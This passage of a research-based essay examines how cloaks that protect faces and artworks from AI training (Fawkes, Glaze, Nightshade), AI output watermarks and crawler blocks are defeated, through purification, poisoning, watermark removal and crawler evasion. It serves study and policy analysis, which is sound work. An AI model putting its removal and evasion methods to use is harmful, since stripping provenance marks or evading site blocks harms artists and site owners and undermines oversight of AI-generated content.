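3. Faces change slowly. A model trained on photos of someone at 20 can still reliably recognise them at 30, so a copied photo stays useful for years.
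4. A cloak therefore has to work against every model that anybody builds in those years, while the trainer needs only one model that resists it.
5. Researchers are still improving facial recognition, so a model that resists any given cloak is likely to appear.
6. Cloaks therefore cannot protect faces for long. There is not even an arms race, because a better cloak helps only with photos that nobody has copied yet, and the trainer can recognise the person from the old ones.

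Earlier researchers had judged cloaks by a one-round game. The user alters a set of photos, and the trainer builds a model from them. The user wins if the model misidentifies a new, unaltered photo and the alterations were too small for people to mind, so a cloak can win by fooling today's models.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues modelled the contest between users and trainers as a game of many rounds. In each round the user posts new photos, perhaps with an improved cloak, and the trainer adds them to those already collected. Suppose that in round 5 the trainer discovers a method that defeats the cloaks from rounds 1 to 3. The trainer can then build a model from those three rounds alone. The user's better cloaks in rounds 4 and 5 make no difference, because the model already recognises her face.

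If each year's new models have a 30% chance of defeating a particular cloak, the cloak survives n years with probability 0.7ⁿ, which is 70% after one year, 17% after five and 3% after ten. The 30% is invented, but any constant yearly risk would bring the probability close to zero over a long enough time.

### Testing Fawkes and LowKey

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the argument on FaceScrub, which contains more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, they treated one celebrity as the user and cloaked all of that person's training photos, which were 70% of the total. The model then tried to identify the person in the remaining, uncloaked photos. They repeated each test with 20 different celebrities and averaged the results. An ordinary model misidentified 8% of the photos when the person had not used a cloak, and between 55% and 77% when they had.

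A trainer who knows about the tools can defeat them at once. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran Fawkes and LowKey on photos of half the celebrities, then trained the model to treat cloaked and uncloaked photos of the same person alike. Afterwards it recognised cloak users as well as anyone else. They also trained a detector on photos of 25 people, and it picked out cloaked photos of 20 others with 99.8% precision and recall, so it raised almost no false alarms and missed almost no cloaked photos. They needed only the access to the tools that any member of the public has.

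A trainer who has never heard of the tools can just wait. The next table shows how cloaks performed against models whose makers had not prepared for them. All the models are for facial recognition except CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned on faces.

| Tool | Released | Models it fooled | Models that still recognised the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | WebFace, which it was designed to fool | The other six |
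| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | Celeb1M, FaceNet, VGG-Face and ArcFace | MagFace (March 2021) and CLIP (January 2021) |
| LowKey | January 2021 | The standard face models, including MagFace | CLIP (January 2021) |

MagFace appeared eight months after the first version of Fawkes and a month before the improved version, so the improved version was already out of date when it was released. The evidence against LowKey is a little weaker, because Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did not know of any working recognition system built on CLIP. A toolmaker could design a new cloak to fool CLIP, but it would protect only photos not yet posted.

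Upgrading did not protect earlier users either. Fawkes 1.0 fooled Celeb1M every time when a person had used it on all her photos, but only 6% of the time when she had cloaked half of them with the old version. Even one uncloaked photo greatly reduced the protection, and most people have photos online from before these tools existed.

The experiments used tidy, aligned photos and only one cloaking user at a time, which may have made the trainer's job easier. But they counted only the model's top guess, whereas police might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates.

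Waiting costs the trainer almost nothing. At an assumed 200 kilobytes per photo and two cents per gigabyte per month, a million photos cost about $4 a month to store. Meanwhile, the trainer can use better models that other people publish. OpenAI paid for CLIP, but anyone could then download it, including a stalker with a single graphics card. A film star who hired the best engineers to design her cloak would still have to release the photo before the trainer chose a model. Wealth therefore does not decide this contest, although somebody's wealth helps to produce the models that defeat the cloaks.

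### Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze, which the Chicago laboratory released in March 2023, applies the idea to artistic style. It is meant to stop people from imitating an artist by fine-tuning an image generator on the artist's work.

1. It compares the artist's style with those of well-known artists and picks a target style, T, at random from among those that are fairly distant from it.
2. An image generator redraws the picture x in the target style while keeping its subject and layout. The result is Ω(x, T).
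3. The program looks for a small change, δ, that gives the original picture nearly the same features as the redrawn one. It does this by minimising

‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α × max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0).

Here Φ is the feature extractor, LPIPS estimates how visible the change is to people, p is the amount of visible change allowed, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. A generator's features record objects, positions and colours as well as style, so without the redrawing step, most of the allowed change would go into shifting features unrelated to style. At the usual setting, the program takes about a minute per picture on a good graphics card and seven on an ordinary processor, and more than 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed were willing to post the result.

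In the Glaze paper, Shan and colleagues responded to the argument about faces by training an image generator on cloaked pictures to make it resist Glaze, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had done with facial recognition. Artists still rated the protection successful more than 88% of the time. A face recogniser outputs a name, which usually comes out right if training weakens the cloak somewhat, but a generator outputs a picture, in which any remaining shift in style is visible. Training the generator harder also made its pictures worse. These are good reasons to expect that cloaks on artworks will be harder to defeat than cloaks on faces, but artists still have to commit first. Shan and colleagues accepted that a future method might expose art that Glaze had already protected.

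Nightshade, released in January 2024, is meant to damage the general model that everybody uses. It works because even a huge training collection contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. In a popular set of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns in the captions appeared with fewer than 240,000 pictures each. To make a model confuse dogs with cats, the program generates typical pictures of cats, then subtly alters real photos of dogs until their features match those of the cats. The altered photos still look like dogs to people and keep their captions. A model that trains on enough of them learns to draw a cat when someone asks for a dog.

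In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues updated existing models with 100,000 new pictures and found that 50 altered ones were enough to spoil a concept 70–80% of the time. The damage spread to related words such as "puppy" and "husky". Spoiling 250 concepts with 100 pictures each badly degraded one model's output for almost any request. When they trained a smaller model from scratch, the attack required altered pictures equal to about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. If that ratio held for a concept with 240,000 related pictures, the attack would take about 4,800 altered ones, far too many for most individual artists but feasible for a group.

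### Image tools that undo cloaks

In 2023 another research group published IMPRESS, a method for removing the protective changes from cloaked pictures. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that it had little effect except for famous historical artists, whose styles the model had already learned. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) then ran a more careful test in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, which included five historical and five contemporary artists and had people judge the results.

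They tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Mist is another group's cloak for artworks, and Anti-DreamBooth was designed to stop people from making fake pictures of a particular person. For each artist, they cloaked 18 pictures at the strongest setting and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them with a publicly available script. The model then drew ten subjects, such as a shoe or an astronaut on a horse, in the artist's style. Paid annotators compared each picture with one from a model trained on the artist's uncloaked work, with five judging quality and five judging style. The success rate is the share who preferred the picture from the model trained on cloaked work, averaged over the two questions. A rate of 50% means the cloak made no detectable difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked very well.

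Imitation of artworks protected with Glaze succeeded 30% of the time, even with no attempt to bypass the protection. The Glaze paper's results implied a rate of at most 10%. The two teams used slightly different fine-tuning scripts, and artists can't control which script an imitator uses.

Hönig and colleagues then tried four ways of removing the cloaks. The most effective, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to the cloaked picture and runs it through an upscaler, a program that enlarges pictures and fills in missing detail. The noise masks the cloak, and the upscaler, which was trained on noisy pictures, removes the noise. The median success rate across artists was above 40% against all three cloaking tools. It was about the same for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%), contrary to what the Glaze team had found with IMPRESS. When the imitator tried all four methods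 and kept the best picture each time, the results beat those from uncloaked work, although the imitator had four tries per picture instead of one.

A median a little above 40% means that the cloaks still had some effect, but probably not enough to protect an artist's income. The study covered only ten artists, and most of its judges were not artists, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part. Hönig and colleagues point out that people without training in art are also the customers imitations might draw away.

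Noisy upscaling uses only tools that existed before Glaze, so imitators did not have to wait for new ones. They also needed little money. A university laboratory with research grants and advice from professional artists built the cloak, and a person with free software could largely undo it. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) reports that a simple text instruction to an ordinary image-editing model now does the same to six protection schemes.

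Hönig and colleagues told the toolmakers about their attack before publishing it, and Glaze 2.1 was meant to resist it. The Glaze team accepted in a note on its website that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It argued that the method also destroys much of the original picture, because the upscaler replaces many of the artist's pixels with guesses. It said this damage is worst for faces, textured art and high-contrast art. Flat, smooth styles such as cartoons are the most exposed to the attack.

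The note also rejected the view that an imperfect tool is worse than none, pointing out that virus scanners and spam filters are useful even though attackers regularly get past them. But this comparison is fair only for new work. A provider that improves its spam filter can use it on all future mail. An artist who improves her cloak can use it on new pictures and replace the old ones on her website, but she cannot reach copies that somebody has already saved.

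The harm from a false sense of security also depends on what people would do without the tool. Someone who would otherwise have kept her face off the internet may lose a great deal by trusting Fawkes. Most artists have to show their work to find customers. In the Glaze survey, 53% of the artists who posted online expected to reduce or remove their online work because of AI imitation, and 55% of those thought doing so would significantly hurt their careers. An artist who would have posted anyway loses little more than some time and a little picture quality by using a weak cloak.

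### Detecting and stripping cloaks in bulk

The Nightshade paper tested several ways for a developer to filter out altered pictures, and none worked well. Flagging pictures that were unusually hard for a model to learn caught 47% of the altered ones but also wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary ones. Checking whether pictures matched their captions did no better.

Two years later, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures with no false alarms in their tests. They used the approach that had worked on Fawkes and LowKey. They ran the publicly available tools on many pictures to get examples of what the tools add, then trained a program to recognise the additions. Given a new picture x, the program estimates the added pattern δ̂ and subtracts it, leaving x − δ̂. One trained program could recognise the output of several tools.

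*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) reports that the changes Glaze and Nightshade make to a picture follow its content in regular ways that a program can learn. Applying one tool after the other makes the result easier to detect.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested in a footnote that a cloak might use secret randomness, different for every user, so that a trainer who studied one person's cloaks would learn nothing about another's. They called designing such a cloak an open problem and noted that a trainer could still defeat it by waiting for better models.

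The Chicago tools already contain some randomness. Glaze picks its target style partly at random, and Nightshade picks its captions at random so that developers cannot repeat the process exactly. According to Glaze's home page, the program's effect differs from picture to picture, and the team keeps the source code private to make attacks harder. LightShed got past these measures because its makers could run the tools as often as they liked. Any tool that artists can download is also available to people who want to remove its cloaks, so the program has to generate a separate secret for each artist.

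Foerster and colleagues wanted to help toolmakers build better cloaks. One of them, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, told the University of Cambridge that he saw the work as "a chance to co-evolve defenses", and LightShed's website offers the code only to researchers who ask for it. That restriction may slow down an individual imitator, but a developer's engineers could probably build their own version from the published description. A large staff would help them do this, although a few academics did the original work.

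### Raising the price of unlicensed pictures

The Chicago team does not claim that its tools will work forever, and MediaNama (2024) reported the team's warning that Nightshade was unlikely to remain future-proof. The team defends Nightshade mainly by the economic aim that Zheng described. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art into ‘Poison’ for Generative AI Image Engines* quotes the team's website, which calls the extra cost "a small incremental price" on each picture. On this view, a working bypass does not defeat the tool's purpose, because the developer still has to pay for it.

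Checking pictures for protective changes may cost developers very little. If a detector like LightShed checked 50 pictures a second on a processor that rents for $2 an hour, checking 5 billion pictures would take about 28,000 hours and cost about $56,000. Licensing them at one cent per picture would cost $50 million, about 900 times as much. The speed and rental price are guesses, but the $56,000 estimate would have to be about 900 times too low before licensing became cheaper.

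The developer also risks missing some altered pictures and spoiling a model. The Nightshade paper says that the main remedy would then be to go back to an earlier version, which wastes the money spent on the training run. For the first version of Stable Diffusion that was $600,000, still far below the cost of the licences. Newer models cost much more to train, so the threat to them is larger, but it also makes sense to spend more on a good detector.

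Deterrence works better if the artist only asks for her work to be left out of training, since a developer who filters out her altered pictures is doing what she wants. A detector as accurate as LightShed would then help her, because it would find nearly all of them. She loses only if the developer removes the changes and uses the pictures. A company is unlikely to do that for any one artist, but an individual who wants to copy her style has a strong reason to, and needs to clean only about 20 pictures.

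### One setting for every picture

An artist cannot easily tell how well a cloak works on her own picture, even before anyone tries to remove it. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six published cloaking methods, at nine strengths each, on 300 artworks ranging from historical paintings to modern digital art. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each cloaked picture separately and scored how badly the imitations turned out. Five people chose the passing score, at which about half of the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use.

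Current tools use one method at one strength for every picture. This left 17.8% of the artworks below the passing score on a standard measure of style, including 48.4% of the quarter that were hardest to protect. Pictures that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard with the others, so switching tools would often not have helped. Kang and colleagues built PATINA, a program that makes a short trial cloak, predicts how well each method would do, and picks the weakest one that should pass. At the same average visibility, it reduced the failures to 3.8% overall and 3.0% among the hardest pictures.

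Noisy upscaling undid much of this protection. Even with the best single method at full strength, only 54% of the artworks passed afterwards. PATINA can warn artists when no method is likely to protect a picture. It flagged 48% of the artworks, and 33% of those passed, compared with 74% of the rest.

The passing score is lenient, because an imitator can generate 20 pictures and keep the ten that come out well. The study also relied on automatic scores, which Hönig and colleagues consider unreliable for style, and it did not include Glaze or Nightshade. But a warning before posting is particularly useful to the side that has to commit first. An artist who learns that a picture is hard to protect can post a small or low-resolution version or keep it offline, but neither helps once somebody has copied the original.

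### Whether anybody strips cloaks

Nobody outside the companies knows whether AI developers remove cloaks. In these experiments, academics acted as the developer or the imitator. The Glaze paper comes closest to a field test. It tested cloaked works by 23 artists on Scenario, a commercial service that trains image models on customers' pictures. Artists rated the protection successful more than 92% of the time, so the service was apparently not removing cloaks effectively in 2023.

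Developers may have had no reason to try to defeat cloaks. According to LightShed's website, Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded 8.8 million times in total. If each download had led to ten cloaked pictures on the web, those pictures would make up less than 2% of a collection of 5 billion. A developer may also weaken cloaks without trying, since an ordinary fine-tuning script was enough to reduce Glaze's effect in Hönig's study. Newer image generators have a different internal design from the Stable Diffusion versions used in most of these tests, and Kang and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to the newer generators.

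An outside researcher could test whether cloaks work in practice. She could commission artworks in several invented styles, post half of them with cloaks and half without, each set under a made-up artist's name, and wait for new models. If the models imitated both sets equally well, the cloaks were failing, whether or not anyone had removed them on purpose. She would need to post enough copies of each picture for a model to learn the style.

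### Which artists and which data

For artists, the order of moves matters most when their style is settled and their old pictures are already online. According to Glaze's home page, the program gives little or no protection to styles that the main image models have already learned, such as Van Gogh's or popular kinds of anime. An established illustrator with ten years of unprotected work on the web can expect little more help from it.

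Artists who are still developing have better prospects, because their old work becomes a worse guide to what they do now. People protecting photos of their faces don't have this advantage. In the Glaze survey, more than 40% of artists with work online expected to increase the amount by over a quarter each year. If an artist with 100 pictures online added 25 cloaked ones a year, a quarter of her online work would be cloaked after 16 months. At that share, artists in the Glaze tests still rated the protection successful 87% of the time. More than 81% said that their style had changed over their careers, and half of those were less worried about people copying their old styles.

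A cloak can also be more useful for work that needs protection only briefly. With the invented 30% yearly risk, it has a 70% chance of lasting the year in which a book cover or film poster earns most of its money, but a 3% chance of lasting the ten years in which a face stays recognisable. These odds apply only to bypassers who wait for better models. Anyone willing to run noisy upscaling can do it today, so new work is safer mainly from people who copy in bulk and do not check what they have collected.

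The argument also fails when the person seeking protection can move last. Someone who wears make-up or patterned glasses to confuse a camera chooses them after the operator has installed the recognition model, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this order favours her. She keeps this advantage only while the operator relies on an immediate answer. If the operator keeps the footage, a better model can search it years later, and she can't change the disguise she wore that day, just as she can't change the cloak on a photo she has already posted.

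## One bypass used on many targets: watermark removal

Noisy upscaling weakened all three of the cloaks that Hönig and colleagues tested, and an imitator can run the same steps on any artist's pictures. This is an example of reuse, where somebody finds a method once and other people apply it to many targets with little extra work. Watermarks are hidden signals in a file or a model's output that let someone check its origin later. Removing them is a good test of how much reuse matters, because the blockers, media companies and AI developers, are usually much richer than the bypassers.

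### When reuse pays

Suppose a method costs F to find and c to apply to each of N targets. It pays if each target is worth more than

F/N + c.

In an invented example where F is $50,000 and c is one cent, a single target must be worth just over $50,000, but each of a million targets needs to be worth only six cents. If the targets use k different protections and each protection needs its own method, the threshold rises to kF/N + c, which is about $50 for 1,000 protections across the same million targets.

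If 300 people each have a 1% chance of finding a bypass, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will. Once somebody publishes the method, even the poorest of them can use it. Reuse helps rich bypassers too, because it favours the side that needs only one discovery over the side that has to prevent every one.

### Four music watermarks in three weeks

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, invited the public to break six of its anti-piracy technologies. Four were audio watermarks, apparently meant to help players reject marked songs that somebody had compressed, as people did to swap music online. For each watermark, SDMI supplied a song without the mark, the same song with it, and a different marked song. Contestants had to make the mark in the third song undetectable without spoiling the sound, and could submit attempts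 to an online checker.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, McGregor and colleagues, 2001) describes how a small group, mostly from Princeton and Rice, beat all four watermarks within the three weeks allowed. They had no documentation, but comparing the two versions of the first song showed them what each mark added. One scheme added pairs of faint echoes whose delays changed every fiftieth of a second, in a pattern that seemed to repeat every 16 steps. The researchers then found what looked like the same scheme in a published patent. Another detector apparently relied on short bursts of sound near a single pitch, so shifting the pitch slightly defeated it. They defeated a third mark by slightly distorting the timing, a method they had worked out while studying the echoes.

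SDMI's expert listeners accepted the sound quality of the attacks on one watermark, but people still disputed whether the attacks on the other watermarks had damaged the music. The paired clips and the checker made the attackers' task easier, but Craver and colleagues point out that a real pirate would have had more information and no three-week limit.

SDMI offered a small cash payment to successful contestants who signed a confidentiality agreement. The group declined the money so it could publish. According to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*, SDMI's lawyer warned the researchers in April 2001 that disclosure could lead to legal action. IT World Canada reported that they presented the paper at a security conference in Washington later that year. The companies could afford lawyers and engineers, but the legal threat only delayed publication.

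### One unprotected copy

Four Microsoft employees soon made a more general argument that copy protection would fail. Biddle, England and colleagues (2002), in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways people copy and share files, from swapping discs to internet services. They started from three assumptions:

1. Some of the people who receive any widely distributed work will be able to copy it.
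2. People will copy works if they can and want to.
3. Fast connections link these people.

If a million people buy a protected film and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking and sharing it, the chance that at least one copy leaks is 99.995%. The others can then download the unprotected film without any skill.

Both the method of breaking a protection system and the files it unlocks can be reused. Biddle and colleagues call a system "break once, break everywhere" if breaking one person's copy reveals how to break the rest. DVD encryption was like this, and people spread the code for defeating it on websites and even T-shirts. A system can avoid the problem by making each customer's copy different enough that the same break doesn't work on the others. But once one player has unlocked a film, people can still share it.

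Some legislators wanted to require every player to check for watermarks. Biddle and colleagues expected this to fail, since a player that refuses some files is less useful than one that plays them all. Every detector would also need the secret key, so pirates could extract it from one device and use it against all of them. Manufacturers could not replace the hardware in people's homes each time this happened.

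Biddle and colleagues considered the law a more serious threat to file sharing. Napster, the first popular music-sharing service, kept a central index of songs, and courts forced it to police that index. The index was a bottleneck, like the spammers' banks. Later services had no central index, but a small share of users supplied most of the files, and copyright owners could sue them. Biddle and colleagues advised sellers to compete on convenience and price instead of adding restrictions. In 2009 Apple, with the record companies' agreement, stopped putting copy protection on the songs it sold.

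### How a watermark gets into AI output

An AI developer can add a mark while its model is producing the output, which leaves more room to hide it than a record company had in a finished song. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from several likely ones. In a widely studied scheme called KGW, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which part of the vocabulary counts as "green", and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens.

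If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green at each step and a text of n tokens contains g green ones, the detector computes

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If a text contains 140, z is 5.7, and an unmarked text has less than a one in 100 million chance of scoring that high. If someone edits the text until only 110 are green, z falls to 1.4. A detector sensitive enough to catch the edited text would also flag nearly one in ten unmarked texts. The watermark also requires a choice between words, so it cannot be added to an answer that has only one correct wording.

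Image watermarks often hide a string of bits, which a decoder reads back and compares with the expected string. An unmarked picture should match about 50 bits of a 100-bit message by chance, and only about one in 25,000 would match 70 or more. Some schemes add the message to a finished picture, while others build a pattern into the process that generates it.

### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

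Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without seriously damaging the output. A weak watermark survives only certain kinds of change, such as small edits. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions: the remover can judge an answer's quality, and can make small random edits that sometimes preserve that quality and eventually lead to any other good answer.

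1. A useful watermark raises few false alarms, so an answer written without knowledge of the key will almost never carry it.
2. The remover does not have to keep the original meaning. For a student who wants a good grade, a different essay of the same quality will do.
3. The remover makes a small random edit, keeps it if the quality has not dropped, and repeats.
4. After enough edits, the result no longer depends on which good answer the remover started with.
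5. The key influenced only that first answer, so the final one is no more likely to trigger the detector than an answer by someone who never saw the marked text.

If the false-alarm rate is ε, the remover has about a (1 − ε)/2 chance of success under the simplest version of the theorem, or 45% when ε is 10%. Under broader conditions the chance approaches 1 − ε, or 90%. The number of edits needed depends on how quickly they erase the influence of the starting point and how often an edit preserves quality.

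The method does not require the key, or even knowledge of which watermark the developer used, so one program could work against every scheme. Zhang and colleagues tried it on 200-token news passages with three text watermarks. Average detection z-scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.2 before the attack and from 0.7 to 1.6 after it. GPT-4, acting as judge, only slightly preferred the original texts. The researchers also removed two image watermarks with little loss of quality.

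They defend the first assumption by arguing that a model able to write a good answer should be able to recognise one. For the second, they point out that watermarking requires many good answers to choose from. They also expect better models to favour the remover, because users can attach more conditions to their requests, which leaves fewer acceptable answers in which to hide a mark.

### How well the assumptions hold for text

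Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025). They edited watermarked texts hundreds of times, then asked a language model which of two original texts each result came from. If the edits had erased the influence of the starting point, the model could only have guessed. With help from two stronger models on the hardest cases, it identified the right original in all 4,555 tests.

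To test the first assumption, they collected human judgments of 795 edits and compared automatic judges with them. The best automatic judge scored 77%. They then ran the full attack on three watermarks, using seven editing methods. It removed the watermark in 26% of cases on average, but in only about 10% after human reviewers rejected texts that had got worse. The best combination of editing method and target succeeded 49% of the time after review.

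The first test weakens the argument less than it seems to. Erasing every trace of the original draft is enough to remove a watermark, but a text can also lose its watermark while still showing which draft it came from. The detector was also fairly strict and would flag around 2% of unmarked texts. A school would want far fewer false alarms, and a more cautious threshold would let more edited texts through. The judges date from early 2025, and Harel-Canada and colleagues expected better ones to make the attack easier. The attack would therefore probably succeed more than 10% of the time today.

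Each attempt also costs money. One editing method took 213 seconds per step, so the 100 steps allowed would take almost six hours per text. At $2 an hour for a processor, that is about $12, far more than most people would pay to disguise an essay. Someone who has an unmarked model of similar quality can skip the attack and use that model to write the essay.

### A contest for image watermarks

Image watermarks have done worse. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* describes a 2024 watermark-removal competition at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, which received 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. The teams knew which type of watermark each picture carried in one track but not in the other. Each track had 300 pictures, and the organisers set the detectors to allow 0.1% false alarms.

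*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, from a university team in Abu Dhabi. The team removed 95.7% of watermarks of unknown type and 96.3% of those of known type, with little damage to the pictures. For one known type, they trained a cleaning program in under two hours on a single graphics card. The second- and third-placed teams also removed at least 87% of the watermarks of each kind, so the result did not depend on one exceptional group.

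Variety made the work harder. The team had to treat the two known types of mark separately, and it sorted the pictures with unknown marks by hand into four groups, based on the traces the marks had left. A few marks were manageable, but if every developer used several and changed them often, each new one might need fresh work. The leaderboard also gave the teams feedback up to five times a day, much as SDMI's checker did for its contestants, whereas someone who strips a mark in private may never learn whether the attempt worked.

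UnMarker, a method published in 2025, can attack a watermark without knowing which scheme produced it. A watermark that survives resizing and compression has to sit in a picture's broader patterns rather than in individual pixels, and UnMarker disrupts those patterns. *DeMark* (2026) reports that UnMarker takes up to five minutes per picture and noticeably reduces quality. At $2 an hour, that is up to 17 cents for one picture and up to $167,000 for a million. Watermark designers have kept responding, and *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes combining two kinds of mark to resist UnMarker.

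### When the bypass tool is an ordinary product

By February 2026, removing an image's protection did not necessarily require a special method. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues gave protected images to ordinary image models with a short instruction to clean them up. They used four openly available models and OpenAI's commercial GPT-4o image generator, none of which had been trained on the protections. The study covered eight cases and six kinds of protection, including watermarks, a barrier to altering photos of faces, and a cloak for art.

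| Protection | What the figures measure | No removal | Ordinary image model | Another removal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable, against altered photos of faces | Faces a manipulation program could reproduce | 0% | 78% | 63% |
| PRC, a watermark added during generation | Marks still detected | 100% | 26% | 28% |
| VINE, a watermark added to finished pictures | Marks still detected | 100% | 88% | 98% |
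| SIREN, a mark meant to carry over into models trained on the pictures | Generated pictures traced to the marked ones | 100% | 2% | 10% |
| Mist, a cloak for art | Imitations with the right artist among a classifier's top three guesses | 1% | 75% | 48% |
| Tree-Ring, a watermark added during generation | Marks still detected | 100% | 68% | 96% (one version of UnMarker) |

The other two cases compared GPT-4o with noisy upscaling and with LightShed on pictures cloaked with Mist. People judged that imitations made after cleaning with GPT-4o fitted the subject better in at least 87% of pairs, although only six people took part.

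VINE is an exception, since the ordinary model barely weakened it. But its watermark sat mostly near the picture's edges, and trimming less than 1% of the picture cut detection to 7%. UnMarker also did better than the ordinary models on Tree-Ring once the researchers let both crop the picture. Detection fell to 18% with UnMarker and 56% with GPT-4o.

Pleimling and colleagues then redesigned two protections to resist the attack, by running a cleaning model while creating the protective change. The new version of UnGANable still failed on 83% of 17 pictures whose protection the attack had already beaten. For SIREN, detection fell from 99% to zero. This is limited evidence, as a better-funded team might find a design that works.

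The results may also slightly overstate how well the attack works. The researchers tried eight instructions and reported the most effective one, which someone without access to a detector could not identify. On the face protection, success ranged from 63% to 78% depending on the wording. GPT-4o can also change the picture slightly, which matters mainly to someone who needs an exact copy rather than any attractive unmarked image.

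In *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that general cleaning is inherently limited because it ignores how a protection works. Their purpose-built attack beat several older general methods, but they did not compare it with the newer image editors. Pleimling and colleagues found that training one of their models on examples of the face protection raised its success from 64% to 70%, while a newer model without that training reached 78%.

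Developers spend heavily to improve image editors for ordinary customers, which also gives people who remove watermarks better tools. A developer can therefore watermark its own images while offering an editor that strips someone else's watermarks. Its spending unintentionally helps the poorer side.

A company that runs an editor on its own servers could limit this by refusing to process marked pictures, or by adding its own mark to everything the editor produces, so that a cleaned picture would still show that it had passed through an AI system. But four of the five models in the study are openly available, and people can run them on their own computers, where no company can enforce either measure.

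### Watermarks for people who leave them alone

Defenders of watermarking reply that a mark can be useful even if a determined person can remove it. Zhang and colleagues accept this for weak watermarks, which can keep AI output out of future training data and make cheating or misinformation less convenient. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures on a website come from AI and people strip the marks from 30 of them. The site can label the other 270, and only about 4% of its unlabelled pictures are then AI-made. But those 30 may include the most harmful pictures, because people who intend to deceive have the strongest reason to remove a mark. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a suspicious picture is genuine.

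Google has made the largest known use of AI watermarks. In November 2025 it said that its SynthID system had marked more than 20 billion pieces of content, and it began letting people check pictures for the watermark in its Gemini app. OpenAI developed a watermark for ChatGPT's text but held it back, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024. In a company survey, nearly a third of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text and a rival did not. Biddle and colleagues saw the same commercial problem with music players that refuse some files.

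Legislators have begun to require marks anyway. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that machines can detect, using methods as robust as is technically feasible. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date. The European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market, and legislators negotiated over a shorter delay.

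California's AI Transparency Act, whose start date legislators moved to August 2, 2026, covers pictures, video and audio from large providers. It requires these providers to embed hidden marks that are permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible, and to offer the public a free detection tool. A newspaper can use the tool to check a suspicious picture, but someone trying to remove a mark can also use it to check whether the attempt worked, unless the provider limits how often people can use it.

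## Identity, intermediaries and law: keeping crawlers off websites

A limit on how often people can use a watermark detector works only if the provider can tell its users apart. Website owners trying to block crawlers also need to tell their visitors apart. Here the owners are the blockers, and the bypassers are developers and other data collectors, who usually have far more money. Owners can accept or refuse each request as it arrives, but they have to judge it by what the visitor's software sends, much of which the visitor can fake.

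### Six ways to recognise a crawler

Every request for a web page comes from a network address. It usually includes a User-Agent, a line of text giving the self-reported name of the visitor's software, such as GPTBot or a version of Chrome. Site owners can use these and several other signs to identify crawlers.

| What the site relies on | How it works | What a crawler must do to get past it |
|---|---|---|
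| robots.txt | The owner posts rules and trusts crawlers to follow them | Ignore the file |
| Declared name | The server refuses requests that carry a listed name | Send another name, usually a browser's |
| Network address | The server refuses addresses that belong to known crawlers or hosting companies | Rent other addresses and pay for the data that passes through them |
| Browser fingerprint | Scripts and connection details show whether the visitor runs an ordinary browser | Run a full browser or imitate one closely |
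| Behaviour | Software looks for visitors that request too many pages, too regularly or for too long | Slow down and spread the requests over many addresses |
| Signed identity | The operator signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature | Get an approved key, or pose as a person, since forging a signature is practically impossible |

A crawler can ignore robots.txt or give a false name for free, however many pages it collects, but it has to pay for rented addresses. Services that rent out home internet connections often charge by the gigabyte. At an assumed $3 per gigabyte and 100 kilobytes per page, crawling a billion pages would cost $300,000, while solving Anubis's puzzles for the same crawl would cost about $100. A large developer could easily pay $300,000 but most individuals could not, so a bigger budget helps with this barrier.

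Automated browsers leave traces that scripts can find. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) loaded 10,000 popular websites with four browser set-ups. Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, was blocked on 15% of the sites when it ran without a visible window, compared with 7% for the other set-ups. The lines of text a browser sends with each request, which any programmer can edit, triggered three-quarters of the blocks that only this set-up met. However, 46% of the sites also checked for properties that only automated browsers have, so many owners could block more than they do. The paper also cites an earlier test in which researchers sent traffic from 20 bot services to their own site, and 45–53% of it evaded the detectors.

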